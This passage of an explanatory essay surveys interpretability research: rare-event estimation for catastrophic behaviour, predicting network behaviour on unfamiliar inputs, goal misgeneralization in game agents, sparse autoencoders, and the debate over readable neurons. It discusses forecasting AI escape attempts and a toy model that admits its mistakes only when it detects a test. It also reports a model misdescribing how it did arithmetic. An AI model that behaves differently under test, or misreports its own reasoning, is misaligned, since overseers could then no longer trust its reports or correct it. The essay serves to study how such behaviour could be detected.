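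ARC's broader conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation, about the size of the network itself, that lets estimates based on the network's structure do at least as well as sampling. For this to be practical, another program would have to build the explanation while the network trained, in about the same time as the training. ARC thinks avoiding a catastrophe would be well worth doubling the cost.

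Even a complete explanation might leave some checking to do. ARC imagines a circuit that takes 100 yes-or-no values, uses only the first ten, and happens to output 1 for 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. An explanation can show that the other 90 values make no difference. But there may be no deeper reason why the figure is 49 per cent and not 50, so someone would still have to run all 1,024 cases.

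### Why trained networks are harder

Depth is one weakness of the method. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its error depends on the ratio of layers to width, raised to the power of the highest order they track. In 2026 ARC and the contest organiser AIcrowd offered prizes for better methods for random networks, and entrants could use sampling. The first prize round used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling", according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

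If the conjecture is right, going from 4 layers to 32 at that width multiplies the limit on the error by 512 when the method tracks three orders. The organisers chose networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep for the second round, which closes on 17 October 2026, to give cumulant methods a better chance. These networks have the same ratio of layers to width as the paper's four-layer networks.

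Training is a more serious obstacle. In a random network, the low-order cumulants contain most of what matters. ARC explains that training selects weights for their combined effect, so particular higher-order patterns can become much more important, and a method that ignores them may be badly wrong. ARC hopes to give its algorithm "advice" about which patterns to follow and to update it at every step of training, but does not yet have a way to do this. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress, though no complete solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained.

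Size is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to analyse, as it was for verification. Wu and colleagues handled four-layer random networks with 327,680 weights each well, while ARC could not explain a trained network with 432. Besides being trained, the smaller network reuses the same weights for each number in the list, which ARC expects to make even random networks much harder to analyse.

Hilton describes an earlier experiment on trained language models, transformers with one to four layers and roughly a million weights. He and a colleague, Gabriel Wu, chose a harmless word such as "tree" to stand for a catastrophe and tried to estimate how often a model would rank it as the most likely next word. They picked words for which this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion random inputs. Each estimation method could use about as much computing as 100,000 runs of the model,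 and they checked the estimates against a billion runs.

The researchers' best white-box method ran the model on a set of inputs and split the numbers in its last hidden layer into two parts. It then combined every first part with every second part, so 1,000 runs gave a million combinations. This assumes the two parts are independent. The main black-box methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs that seem likely to cause the event more often than usual, then corrects for the oversampling. For example, if the researchers made an input 50 times as common as usual, each catastrophe it caused would count as one-fiftieth.

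The white-box method did better than plain sampling, but importance sampling did better still. Hilton pointed out that the distinction between white-box and black-box methods is blurred, since his black-box methods also used the model's internals to work out which words to try. His white-box method used only the last hidden layer, and he hopes that future methods will make much more use of earlier layers.

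## Predicting behaviour on new inputs from a network's internals

Between −π and π, the sine function is almost the same as its degree-9 Taylor polynomial, x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880. At π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 0.007. Beyond π, the gap grows quickly. The sine is also 0 at 2π and 3π, but the polynomial is about 11.9 at 2π and about 796 at 3π.

Suppose a device computes one of these two functions, and reviewers can measure its output only between −π and π, with random errors of about 0.1. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how well any test can tell two such functions apart. The limit depends on √n × ε/σ, where n is the number of measurements, ε is the typical gap between the functions and σ is the typical error. Here ε is about 0.0015. With 100 measurements, no test that treats the two functions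 evenly could be right more than about 53 per cent of the time, and being right 95 per cent of the time would take about 50,000 measurements. Someone who opened the device and read the formula would know at once which function it computes, and could predict its output at 2π.

If measurements were exact, reviewers would not need to open the device, because one reading at π would settle the question. But the example shows that a system's internals can hold information about its behaviour on new inputs that is very hard to get from tests on familiar ones.

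A trained network doesn't contain a formula to read, and it may have learned neither of the functions people expect. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on values of the sine between −π and π, where its average error was 0.3 per cent. Between π and 3π its error was 155.9 per cent, and its output levelled off instead of following the sine or the polynomial. A network of the same design that took sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x did equally well between −π and π, but its error between π and 3π was 0.3 per cent.

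For simple networks, people can sometimes work out from the design how the network will behave far from its training data. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, explain that the output of a ReLU network consists of straight pieces, and that the outermost pieces continue forever. Suppose such a network has learned to approximate x² between −1 and 4, and its last piece has a slope of 8. Its output will be near 16 at x = 4 and near 64 at x = 10, where x² is 100. A reviewer who reads off that last piece can predict the error without running the network.

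Knowing how one part of a network behaves is a less reliable way to predict how the whole network will behave. GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU, grows on one side and flattens towards zero on the other, but when Rocha and colleagues measured a network of GELU units, it diverged on both sides.

### Two rules that fit the same brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) set a similar puzzle for 270 small transformers, which they trained to label strings of brackets as true or false. Under a counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Under a nesting rule, each closing bracket must also close one that is already open. Both rules make "(())" true and "((()" false, but ")(" is true by counting and false by nesting. The training data had no strings like ")(", so either rule would label all of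 it correctly.

The models had one to three layers and between about 53,000 and 153,000 weights. Li and colleagues varied the number of layers, the number of attention heads (units that each compute how much to draw on every token) and the weight decay, a setting that pushes weights towards zero during training. For each combination, they trained 15 models that differed only in their starting weights and data order.

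Every model labelled at least 99 per cent of familiar strings correctly. The models then labelled 1,000 strings like ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but break the nesting rule. 66 models answered "true" every time, as the counting rule requires, while 28 answered "false" at least 90 per cent of the time. Many of the others fell in between.

Another 18 models, all with one layer, labelled a new string true if it began with an opening bracket. They cannot have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early in training, and that the models had learned to override it on familiar strings but not on new ones. A reviewer who had worked out exactly how one of these models handled familiar strings could still have wrongly predicted how it would label new ones.

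### Predicting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues looked at how each attention head treated familiar strings at the point where the model gives its answer. In a string such as "())(((", the third bracket closes nothing, so by that position there have been more closing brackets than opening ones. They called this a violation. They called a head "hierarchical" if its attention separated violations from all other positions in at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings that had both. A model needs to know where violations occur to apply the nesting rule but not to count brackets, so they expected models with such heads to follow the nesting rule on new strings.

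This worked well for the 180 models with two or three layers. Of those with a hierarchical head, 96 per cent followed the nesting rule on most new strings. But 32 per cent of the models that followed the nesting rule had no such head. If nesting were a harmful motive, finding a hierarchical head would be strong evidence that a model had the motive, but finding none would be weak evidence that it didn't. None of the one-layer models had a hierarchical head or learned to nest.

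Li and colleagues also tried to predict the rule without looking inside the models. They scored each method by the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen other model, so guessing would score 0.5. They fitted the methods on 150 models and tested them on the other 120. Hierarchical heads scored 0.85, but the training settings alone scored 0.95, because the number of layers and the weight decay strongly affected which rule a model learned.

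The result changed on models whose combination of layers and weight decay had not appeared among the models used for fitting. Predictions based on training settings scored 0.54, little better than guessing, while those based on hierarchical heads scored 0.73. A developer who has already trained many similar models may therefore learn more about the next one from how those models behaved than from inspecting it. Inspection helps most with a model unlike its predecessors, although it is also less accurate there.

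The researchers repeated the test with 79 larger models, each with about 19 million weights, trained to turn English statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, so "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" becomes "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" A model that moves the first auxiliary instead would produce "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" In the training sentences, the first auxiliary was always the main verb's, so both rules gave the right question.

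Some of the 79 models had an early attention head that concentrated on the main auxiliary just before the question began. Having such a head predicted whether a model would apply the right rule to new sentences, with a score of 0.76. The training settings could not have predicted this, because they were the same for all 79 models, which differed essentially only by chance.

### Parts that predict a rule without causing it

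Hierarchical heads may predict the nesting rule because they carry it out. Li and colleagues tested this by ablation, making every head spread its attention evenly. Some hierarchical heads consistently favour violations of the rule, and models with these heads followed the rule less often after the ablation, which fits this explanation.

Most hierarchical heads were of another type, called sign-matching. Such a head favours violations if the last position in the string is a violation, and favours the other positions if it is not. When heads did this on new strings, disabling them made the model follow the nesting rule more often. The heads predicted nesting even though they hindered it. A developer who wanted a model to count, and disabled these heads because they predict nesting, would have made the model nest more. In the models that form questions, disabling the predictive heads changed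 almost nothing.

A head's role could also change with the input. The new strings all had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so none ended in a violation, and a sign-matching head should have favoured positions other than violations in all of them. But 25 per cent of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on the new ones. A reviewer could have described such a head correctly on thousands of familiar strings and still been wrong about what it would do on the new ones.

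Ablation on familiar inputs also failed to predict behaviour on new ones well. Evening out the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, but changed accuracy on new strings a great deal. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Li and colleagues suggest that models have backup parts that compensate on familiar inputs but fail on unfamiliar ones. If so, a reviewer who disables a part and sees no change on familiar inputs cannot conclude that the part is unimportant.

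These experiments show that people can predict a network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs from what happens inside it on familiar ones. But the researchers designed the tasks themselves and knew the main rules a model might learn. They could also check their predictions across hundreds of models, whereas a company about to release one large model has few others to compare it with. Li and colleagues acknowledge that individual heads may matter less in larger models, and that recognisable patterns are harder to find outside tasks like these.

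### Predicting a language model's mistakes

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a much larger network, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, would answer correctly when they changed the wording or format of a task. Their main method needs a rough account of how the model does the task, and checks whether the model still does it that way after the change.

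One task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The model should answer with the name that appears only once (here, Mary), so at some stage it has to represent whether that name came first or second. Huang and colleagues located the part of the activations that holds this information. To check a new sentence, such as one with names from another language, they copied this part into the model while it processed other sentences it was known to get right. If the copied part represents "first", the model should answer each of those sentences with the first name. If it usually does, they predict that its answer to the new sentence is correct.

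Names from another language lowered the model's accuracy on this task from 98 to 83 per cent. The researchers scored predictions by the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Their method scored 0.997, and the model's own confidence, meaning the probability it gave to the words of its answer, scored 0.767. When they changed the currency format in a task that asked whether a price lay between two amounts, their method scored 0.856 and the best confidence measure 0.631. They tested ten such changes across five tasks, and their method did best on eight.

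The method did worse where the researchers knew less about how the model works. On ordinary questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, confidence scored 0.810 and the method scored 0.785. Questions on law and algebra have little in common beyond the multiple-choice format, so the researchers had no detailed account of how the model answers them that they could check.

Huang and colleagues also found parts in earlier layers that strongly affected the model's answers but were of little use for predicting mistakes. They think the model computes these parts easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. By contrast, a sign-matching head can be a useful warning of a behaviour without causing it.

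Unlike Li and colleagues, Huang and colleagues have to run the model on the new input before they can predict anything about it. Their method could stop a wrong answer before it reaches a patient or a customer, and might also stop a dangerous action if it detected the problem early enough. But reviewers can't use it before release to predict how the model will behave in a situation nobody has tried.

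### Simplified models that match only on familiar inputs

Researchers often simplify a network before they interpret it, for example by keeping only the main directions in which its activations vary, or by sorting similar activations into groups. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a network simplified in this way still behaves like the original on new inputs.

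In one study, researchers trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, to predict which type of bracket should close next. They then simplified the second layer's attention. With as few as four numbers for each token, the simplified version made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns of brackets. On new patterns, the original was almost always right but the simplified version often gave different answers, so anyone who relied on it would have underestimated what the network could do.

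Another simplification had the opposite fault. Attention in these networks falls mostly on one token, so the researchers made it fall entirely on that token. The simplified version matched the original on new patterns up to the familiar nesting depth. On more deeply nested strings, the original was right about 75 per cent of the time and the simplified version slightly more often, so a reviewer who studied the simplified version would have missed some of the original's failures.

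Friedman and colleagues think that simplifying a network keeps its broad features and loses finer ones that matter only on harder inputs. In the bracket models, for example, simplification preserved whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth. This was often enough for familiar strings, but the original models also used more precise information about depth on new strings.

They found a similar problem in models trained to predict the next character in Java code. The simplified versions matched the originals less well on code in JavaScript, PHP and Go, although deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference. The gaps were largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. For one attention head, simplification left 75 per cent of these predictions unchanged in Java but as few as 61 per cent in the other languages. All of the models were small, and the researchers simplified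 only one part at a time. They expect that simplifying many parts together, as a full explanation usually would, could widen the gaps.

### Game-playing agents that learned the wrong goal

The bracket models learned rules for labelling strings. Networks that choose actions can learn a goal their developers didn't intend, which is closer to what safety reviewers fear. The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent avoids enemies and obstacles and gets a reward for reaching a coin.

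In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The agents were still good at the game's obstacles, so they were using their skills to pursue the wrong goal.

An agent can also touch the coin by accident on its way to the end of a level, which makes its goal hard to judge from its score. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, describes a trained agent that got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels where it had been moved, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. When the trained agent missed the coin, it kept going right without turning back.

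People found this problem by moving the coin, not by looking inside the agents. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that more varied training fixed it: agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins placed anywhere. Both the test and the remedy are easy to carry out, but someone first has to suspect that the coin's position matters. In the original levels the coin always stood next to the wall at the end, so a reviewer who found a part of the network that responded to that sight could not have told whether it represented the coin or the wall.

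In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton and others identified parts of a CoinRun agent's network that responded to particular hazards. They then edited the weights to make the agent blind to some of those hazards and, as they expected, it failed more often because of them. They understood what the agent saw well enough to predict the effect of changing it, but this does not show that they could have predicted what the agent would pursue if the coin were moved.

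*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines another of Langosco's agents, which had to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always within a five-by-five area in the top-right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes went to the corner instead. The researchers recorded their predictions as they worked so that they could not later convince themselves that they had expected every result.

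Researchers found several channels inside the network (sets of activations laid out like a map of the maze) that track where the cheese is. Finding these channels isn't enough to conclude that the agent will always go to the cheese, because a network can represent something without pursuing it, and this one seems to have more than one goal. To predict the agent's route through a new maze, a reviewer would also have to know which goal it would pursue there. The researchers looked for maze features that would predict this, using statistics on the agent's behaviour as well as its internals.

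### Training one model to forecast another

In earlier work with Elyoseph, Levy and Goldberg found that people often misread the reasoning that some models write before they answer. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026), Levy, Goldberg and Stickland instead use this reasoning as data for a second model, which they call a Behavior Forecaster.

A forecaster reads one question with the original model's reasoning and answer, then predicts what that model would do in closely related cases. One task is to predict how often the model would give the same answer if asked again, and the other is to predict how much each part of the question matters. If the model gives an answer in all ten runs, but in only two when a particular sentence is removed, that sentence scores 0.8. The researchers obtained the correct values without labelling anything by hand, by running the original model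 about ten times on each version of a question.

The researchers tested the forecasters mainly on OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, using maths problems, factual claims and logic puzzles. The forecasters predicted its behaviour more accurately than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two much larger models that read the same reasoning as ordinary text. The researchers estimate that the forecasters used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. The reasoning evidently contains clues about the model's behaviour that a capable reader misses.

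A forecaster starts as a copy of the model it predicts. It performed worse when the researchers scrambled the copied weights, trained only the final part that makes the prediction, or removed the reasoning from its input. This suggests that the weights help it interpret the text. Like the Alignment Research Center's mechanistic estimates, a forecaster uses a model's internals to produce a number without giving people an explanation they can check.

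Its forecasts also stay close to cases already observed, since each question repeats an earlier one, sometimes with a piece missing. Forecasters trained on two kinds of problem could handle the third only after up to 600 further steps of training on it. A forecaster meant to predict whether an AI would try to escape human control would have to learn from safe imitations of an escape attempt, so the problem that Carlsmith described for behavioural tests would apply here too.

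### Judging an interpretation by its predictions

Interpretability researchers often check an explanation by changing something inside a network and seeing whether the output changes as expected. Li and colleagues argue that researchers should also have to predict how the network will behave on inputs nobody has tried. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that claims about a network's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict failures.

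They give the example of a model that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a gender for "the doctor". Suppose that in its training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Researchers find a unit that makes the model choose the masculine "el". The unit might stand for "doctor", in which case the model is biased, or for "male", in which case the model may only be using the gender given in the sentence. Turning the unit off would have the same effect either way. A sentence about a male nurse would distinguish the two, because the unit should respond only if it stands for "male".

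This standard would help researchers choose between the rival explanations they have found even for tiny networks. It would also reveal explanations that hold only for one kind of text. Lee and colleagues mention a feature, linked to refusing requests, that other researchers had found in chat transcripts but that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

A correct prediction does not prove that an explanation is right. Li and colleagues could often predict a model's rule from its training settings, without explaining its internals. A fair test therefore has to compare inspection with simpler methods, using inputs or models different enough that those methods predict poorly.

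*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that offers this kind of test with more capable models. Entrants examine a model that has solved an olympiad maths problem and predict whether it will still succeed when the problem changes. In one geometry problem, the organisers can change the lengths of a triangle's sides and calculate the new answer automatically. An entrant's program has to decide whether the model will fail on most of the altered versions. The final test uses 30 unpublished problems and about eight models, for roughly 240 cases.

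The organisers tested two simple methods on one model with 8 billion weights, on a task where guessing would be right half the time. A classifier that used the activations at the last token of the problem was right about 58 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 7.5 points. Another, which used signs of the model's confidence while it reasoned, was right about 69 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 10 points. Neither method explains how the model solves the problem, so a method that does must beat 69 per cent to show that the explanation improves prediction.

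## How much of a large language model can be read

An explanation of how a model works can improve forecasts only if researchers can find one. In large language models, they have looked mostly at the units in the MLP layers, which alternate with attention layers in a transformer. They call these units neurons and say that a neuron fires when its activation is strong. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons. If each one responded to a single recognisable thing, reviewers could label them all and then study how they connect.

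In 2023 researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short description of what made each of these neurons fire. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the descriptions captured more than half of the variation in activations for only 5,203 neurons, or about 1.7 per cent of the total. Other researchers then tested the descriptions and found high error rates even among those with the highest confidence.

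### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. A well-known example in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern across several neurons.

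Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes how two neurons could hold five concepts. The neurons' activations can be plotted as a point on a graph, where each concept is a direction 72 degrees from the next. The network measures how strongly a concept is present by how far the point lies in that concept's direction. If only "dog" is present, its reading is 1, its two neighbours read 0.31, and the other two read −0.81. A later unit can subtract 0.31 from each reading and apply ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so that only the "dog" reading remains above zero.

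This goes wrong when two concepts appear together. Suppose "apple" lies between "dog" and "heart" on the circle. If a text mentions a dog and a heart, the reading for "apple" is 0.62 and the readings for "dog" and "heart" are only 0.19 each, so the network detects an apple. But if each concept appears independently in 1 per cent of texts, two or more will appear together in only about one text in 1,000. The network may gain more from representing extra concepts than it loses from these mistakes.

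A reviewer who looked at either neuron alone would see it respond to several unrelated things. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gave this idea some support in real language models. It looked for more than 100 concepts in seven models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and concluded that many neurons in the early layers were in superposition. It also found a great many neurons with a clear meaning.

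### Splitting activations into features

If concepts are patterns across neurons, researchers need a way to separate the patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to convert the first network's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then reconstruct the activations from that list. Its training penalises inaccurate reconstructions and lists with many non-zero numbers. Each position in the list corresponds to a fixed pattern of activations, which researchers treat as a feature. For the two neurons above, an ideal autoencoder would have a list of five numbers, and a text about a dog would make only one of them non-zero.

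In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used this method to extract many readable features from a one-layer transformer. In 2024 their company, Anthropic, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with up to 34 million features. The features accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations at one layer. The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them.

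The unexplained part of a model affects how well it performs. When OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features, GPT-4 did only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic, who has suggested that much of a neural network may be like dark matter, which people cannot observe.

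The features also depend on the autoencoder. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from the same layer of a Llama 3 model, changing only their random starting weights. Each had about 131,000 features, and only 30 per cent were shared. A reviewer who finds no feature that represents deceiving the user in one autoencoder might still find one in another.

In 2025, Google DeepMind tested the method on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of messages absent from the detector's training data. A linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a number and adds up the results, was nearly perfect. Probes that used an autoencoder's features did worse, and the team decided to put less work into autoencoders. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary from Stanford University, mentions that autoencoders also did worse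 than simple methods on a set of tests called AxBench.

These results do not show that autoencoders are useless, because a probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, while an autoencoder's features might reveal something nobody had thought to look for. But researchers need good reasons to believe what they find, and some common quality measures also give high scores to features from transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing.

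### Tracing one answer

Features describe what a model represents at one point in its computation. In 2025 Anthropic published a way to trace how features lead to a particular answer. The researchers trained a more readable substitute for the MLP layers of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They ran a prompt and calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They kept the strongest links and grouped similar features by hand to produce an attribution graph.

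One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with others for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", as the graph implied. Another graph showed two paths for adding 36 and 59, one that estimated the rough size of the answer and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model wrongly described carrying the one, as children learn to do in school.

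When the substitute replaced the original MLP layers, the model's most likely next word stayed the same in only about half of cases. Anthropic's researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a fraction of the computation. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why the model drew on some words and ignored others. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours.

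A graph explains one answer to one prompt. The Dallas graph shows that the model looked up the state before the capital, but a reviewer would need other evidence to know whether it does the same for a city in Brazil.

Researchers may be able to do this kind of tracing without substituting an autoencoder's features for the model's neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a computation can be described with as few active MLP neurons as autoencoder features, and they built a method for tracing answers through the neurons directly. Whether people can read the result depends on what the neurons mean.

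### Cammarata's case for reading neurons

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, helped develop the idea of superposition, but in October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and much of the field had misread the evidence. When he looked again at the images that made the cat-and-car neuron fire, he saw that they shared a V shape. The Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

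He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and adds related ones as it learns. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A reviewer who saw only the trained neuron might think the combination was arbitrary.

Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image model with the V-shape neuron. Almost no neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. When he retrained it with later improvements to the design, keeping its size and training data the same, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smallest versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. This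 is evidence against the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts together because they have too few neurons, since the smallest versions should then have mixed concepts the most.

Not all image models are this clear. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in the image model AlexNet, combinations of neurons gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons did. AlexNet has an old design, so Cammarata could reply that design is the problem there too.

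For language models, his evidence is more preliminary. He now thinks that about 70 per cent of GPT-2 XL's neurons have one main meaning, based on a random sample of 500, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points. In Qwen3-32B, a newer model, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative would count as two poles with one main job each.

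The 2023 figure counted neurons for which a written description captured more than half of the variation in activations. That is a different test from having one main meaning, so these figures do not mean that understanding rose from 1.7 per cent to 70 or 90. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this objection in *I Can See Everything*, although he thinks the essay is good work that people should take seriously.

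The percentages also depend on what counts as one meaning. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that fires weakly for stories about other voyages and for steam engines, so its score depends on whether reviewers count weak activations. He treats the percentages as a rough guide. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers have used several tests for a single meaning, such as whether a neuron fires on similar inputs or plays one causal role, and that the same neuron can pass one test and fail another. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. Earlier in the year, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and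 colleagues, 2026) described neurons with several distinct meanings as widespread in language models.

### How much the labels predict

In November, Cammarata and others at Goodfire published a paper that tests descriptions of neurons by checking predictions made from them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. AI agents experimented on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them.

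Given a description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their activations with ones a model had guessed from the descriptions. Where the neurons fired strongly, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. The researchers also used descriptions to help them write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. They had thus predicted how individual neurons would respond to inputs nobody had tried, which is the kind of prediction Li and colleagues wanted from interpretations, but they had not predicted what the model would write.

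A neuron description that is 95 per cent accurate against random text can also produce many false alarms in use. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and reviewers using its description guess wrong 5 per cent of the time, whether or not it fires. In 100,000 passages, they would correctly flag 95 of the 100 in which it fired and wrongly flag 4,995 in which it did not.

Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons could be ignored for any given token. When they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, the model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by 2.9 per cent. They acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

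inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this measurement on 23 models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within the same rise in loss fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose. The same happened in all four families of dense models, which do not use experts:

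| Family | Weights in smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect label, a person reading one label a second would need about 79 hours to read the labels of the neurons that matter for a single token. People would have to leave most of the reading to other AI systems and trust their summaries.

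A label can also be correct and still omit what a reviewer needs to know. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) published descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reported that they were about as good as a human expert's on automated measures. One of these neurons makes the model more likely to output "John", both in prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its description does not mention John because it covers only what makes the neuron fire, not the neuron's effect on the output.

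Shone and Dunlap (2026) give this example in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* and argue that researchers should look at neurons' effects on the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This supports Cammarata's view that knowledge spread across many neurons can still be readable.

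### From labelled parts to a predictable whole

Suppose a model has two correctly labelled neurons: m outputs 1 when someone asks about a mistake the model made, and t outputs 1 when the model detects a test. A later unit makes the model admit the mistake. If this unit computes ReLU(m), the model admits mistakes whenever someone asks, but if it computes ReLU(m + t − 1), the model admits them only in tests. The labels and the behaviour in every test are the same in both cases, so a reviewer can tell the two models apart only by reading how the neurons combine.

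This is easy with three units, and it shows why people want to look inside, but a large model has too many combinations for a reviewer to check. GPT-2 XL's neurons form about 47 billion pairs and nearly 5 quadrillion groups of three. Labels on single neurons would not show which combinations matter. According to the Hindustan Times, Nanda replied to Cammarata that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks.

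Cammarata expects models to become easier to understand as researchers understand more of them, as in a crossword, where each answer limits what the others can be. If a model uses a dangerous combination, some later neuron may respond to that combination and have its own label, as the unit for admitting mistakes would. But many neurons could instead each push the model slightly towards an action, so that no single neuron represents the decision.

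Weak activations could also be important even if removing them barely changes a model's average loss. Suppose the average loss is 2, so that a rise of 2.9 per cent is 0.058. If switching off the weak activations raised the loss by 10 on one token in a million, the probability the model assigns to the correct token there would fall by a factor of about 22,000, but the average loss would rise by only 0.00001. The measurements by Tigges and colleagues and by inneratom-ai could therefore be almost the same whether or not the discarded activations controlled something rare and important.

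Perfect knowledge of the parts and their connections would still leave some questions open. Nobody could tell from the five-state Turing machine's table, for example, what it would do over a long run. A language model that writes thousands of words, reads them back and acts on replies from the world also goes through a long process, and an explanation of one step may be little help in predicting where that process leads.

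This may be why estimates of how much people understand differ so much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote in response to Cammarata that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Hilton's colleagues could describe five of the units in AlgZoo's 432-weight network but still could not estimate its accuracy well. By that standard, finding a recognisable main job for 90 per cent of neuron poles is only a beginning. The same report quotes Chris Potts of Stanford calling the essay little more than a hunch.

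### Ambitious and practical aims

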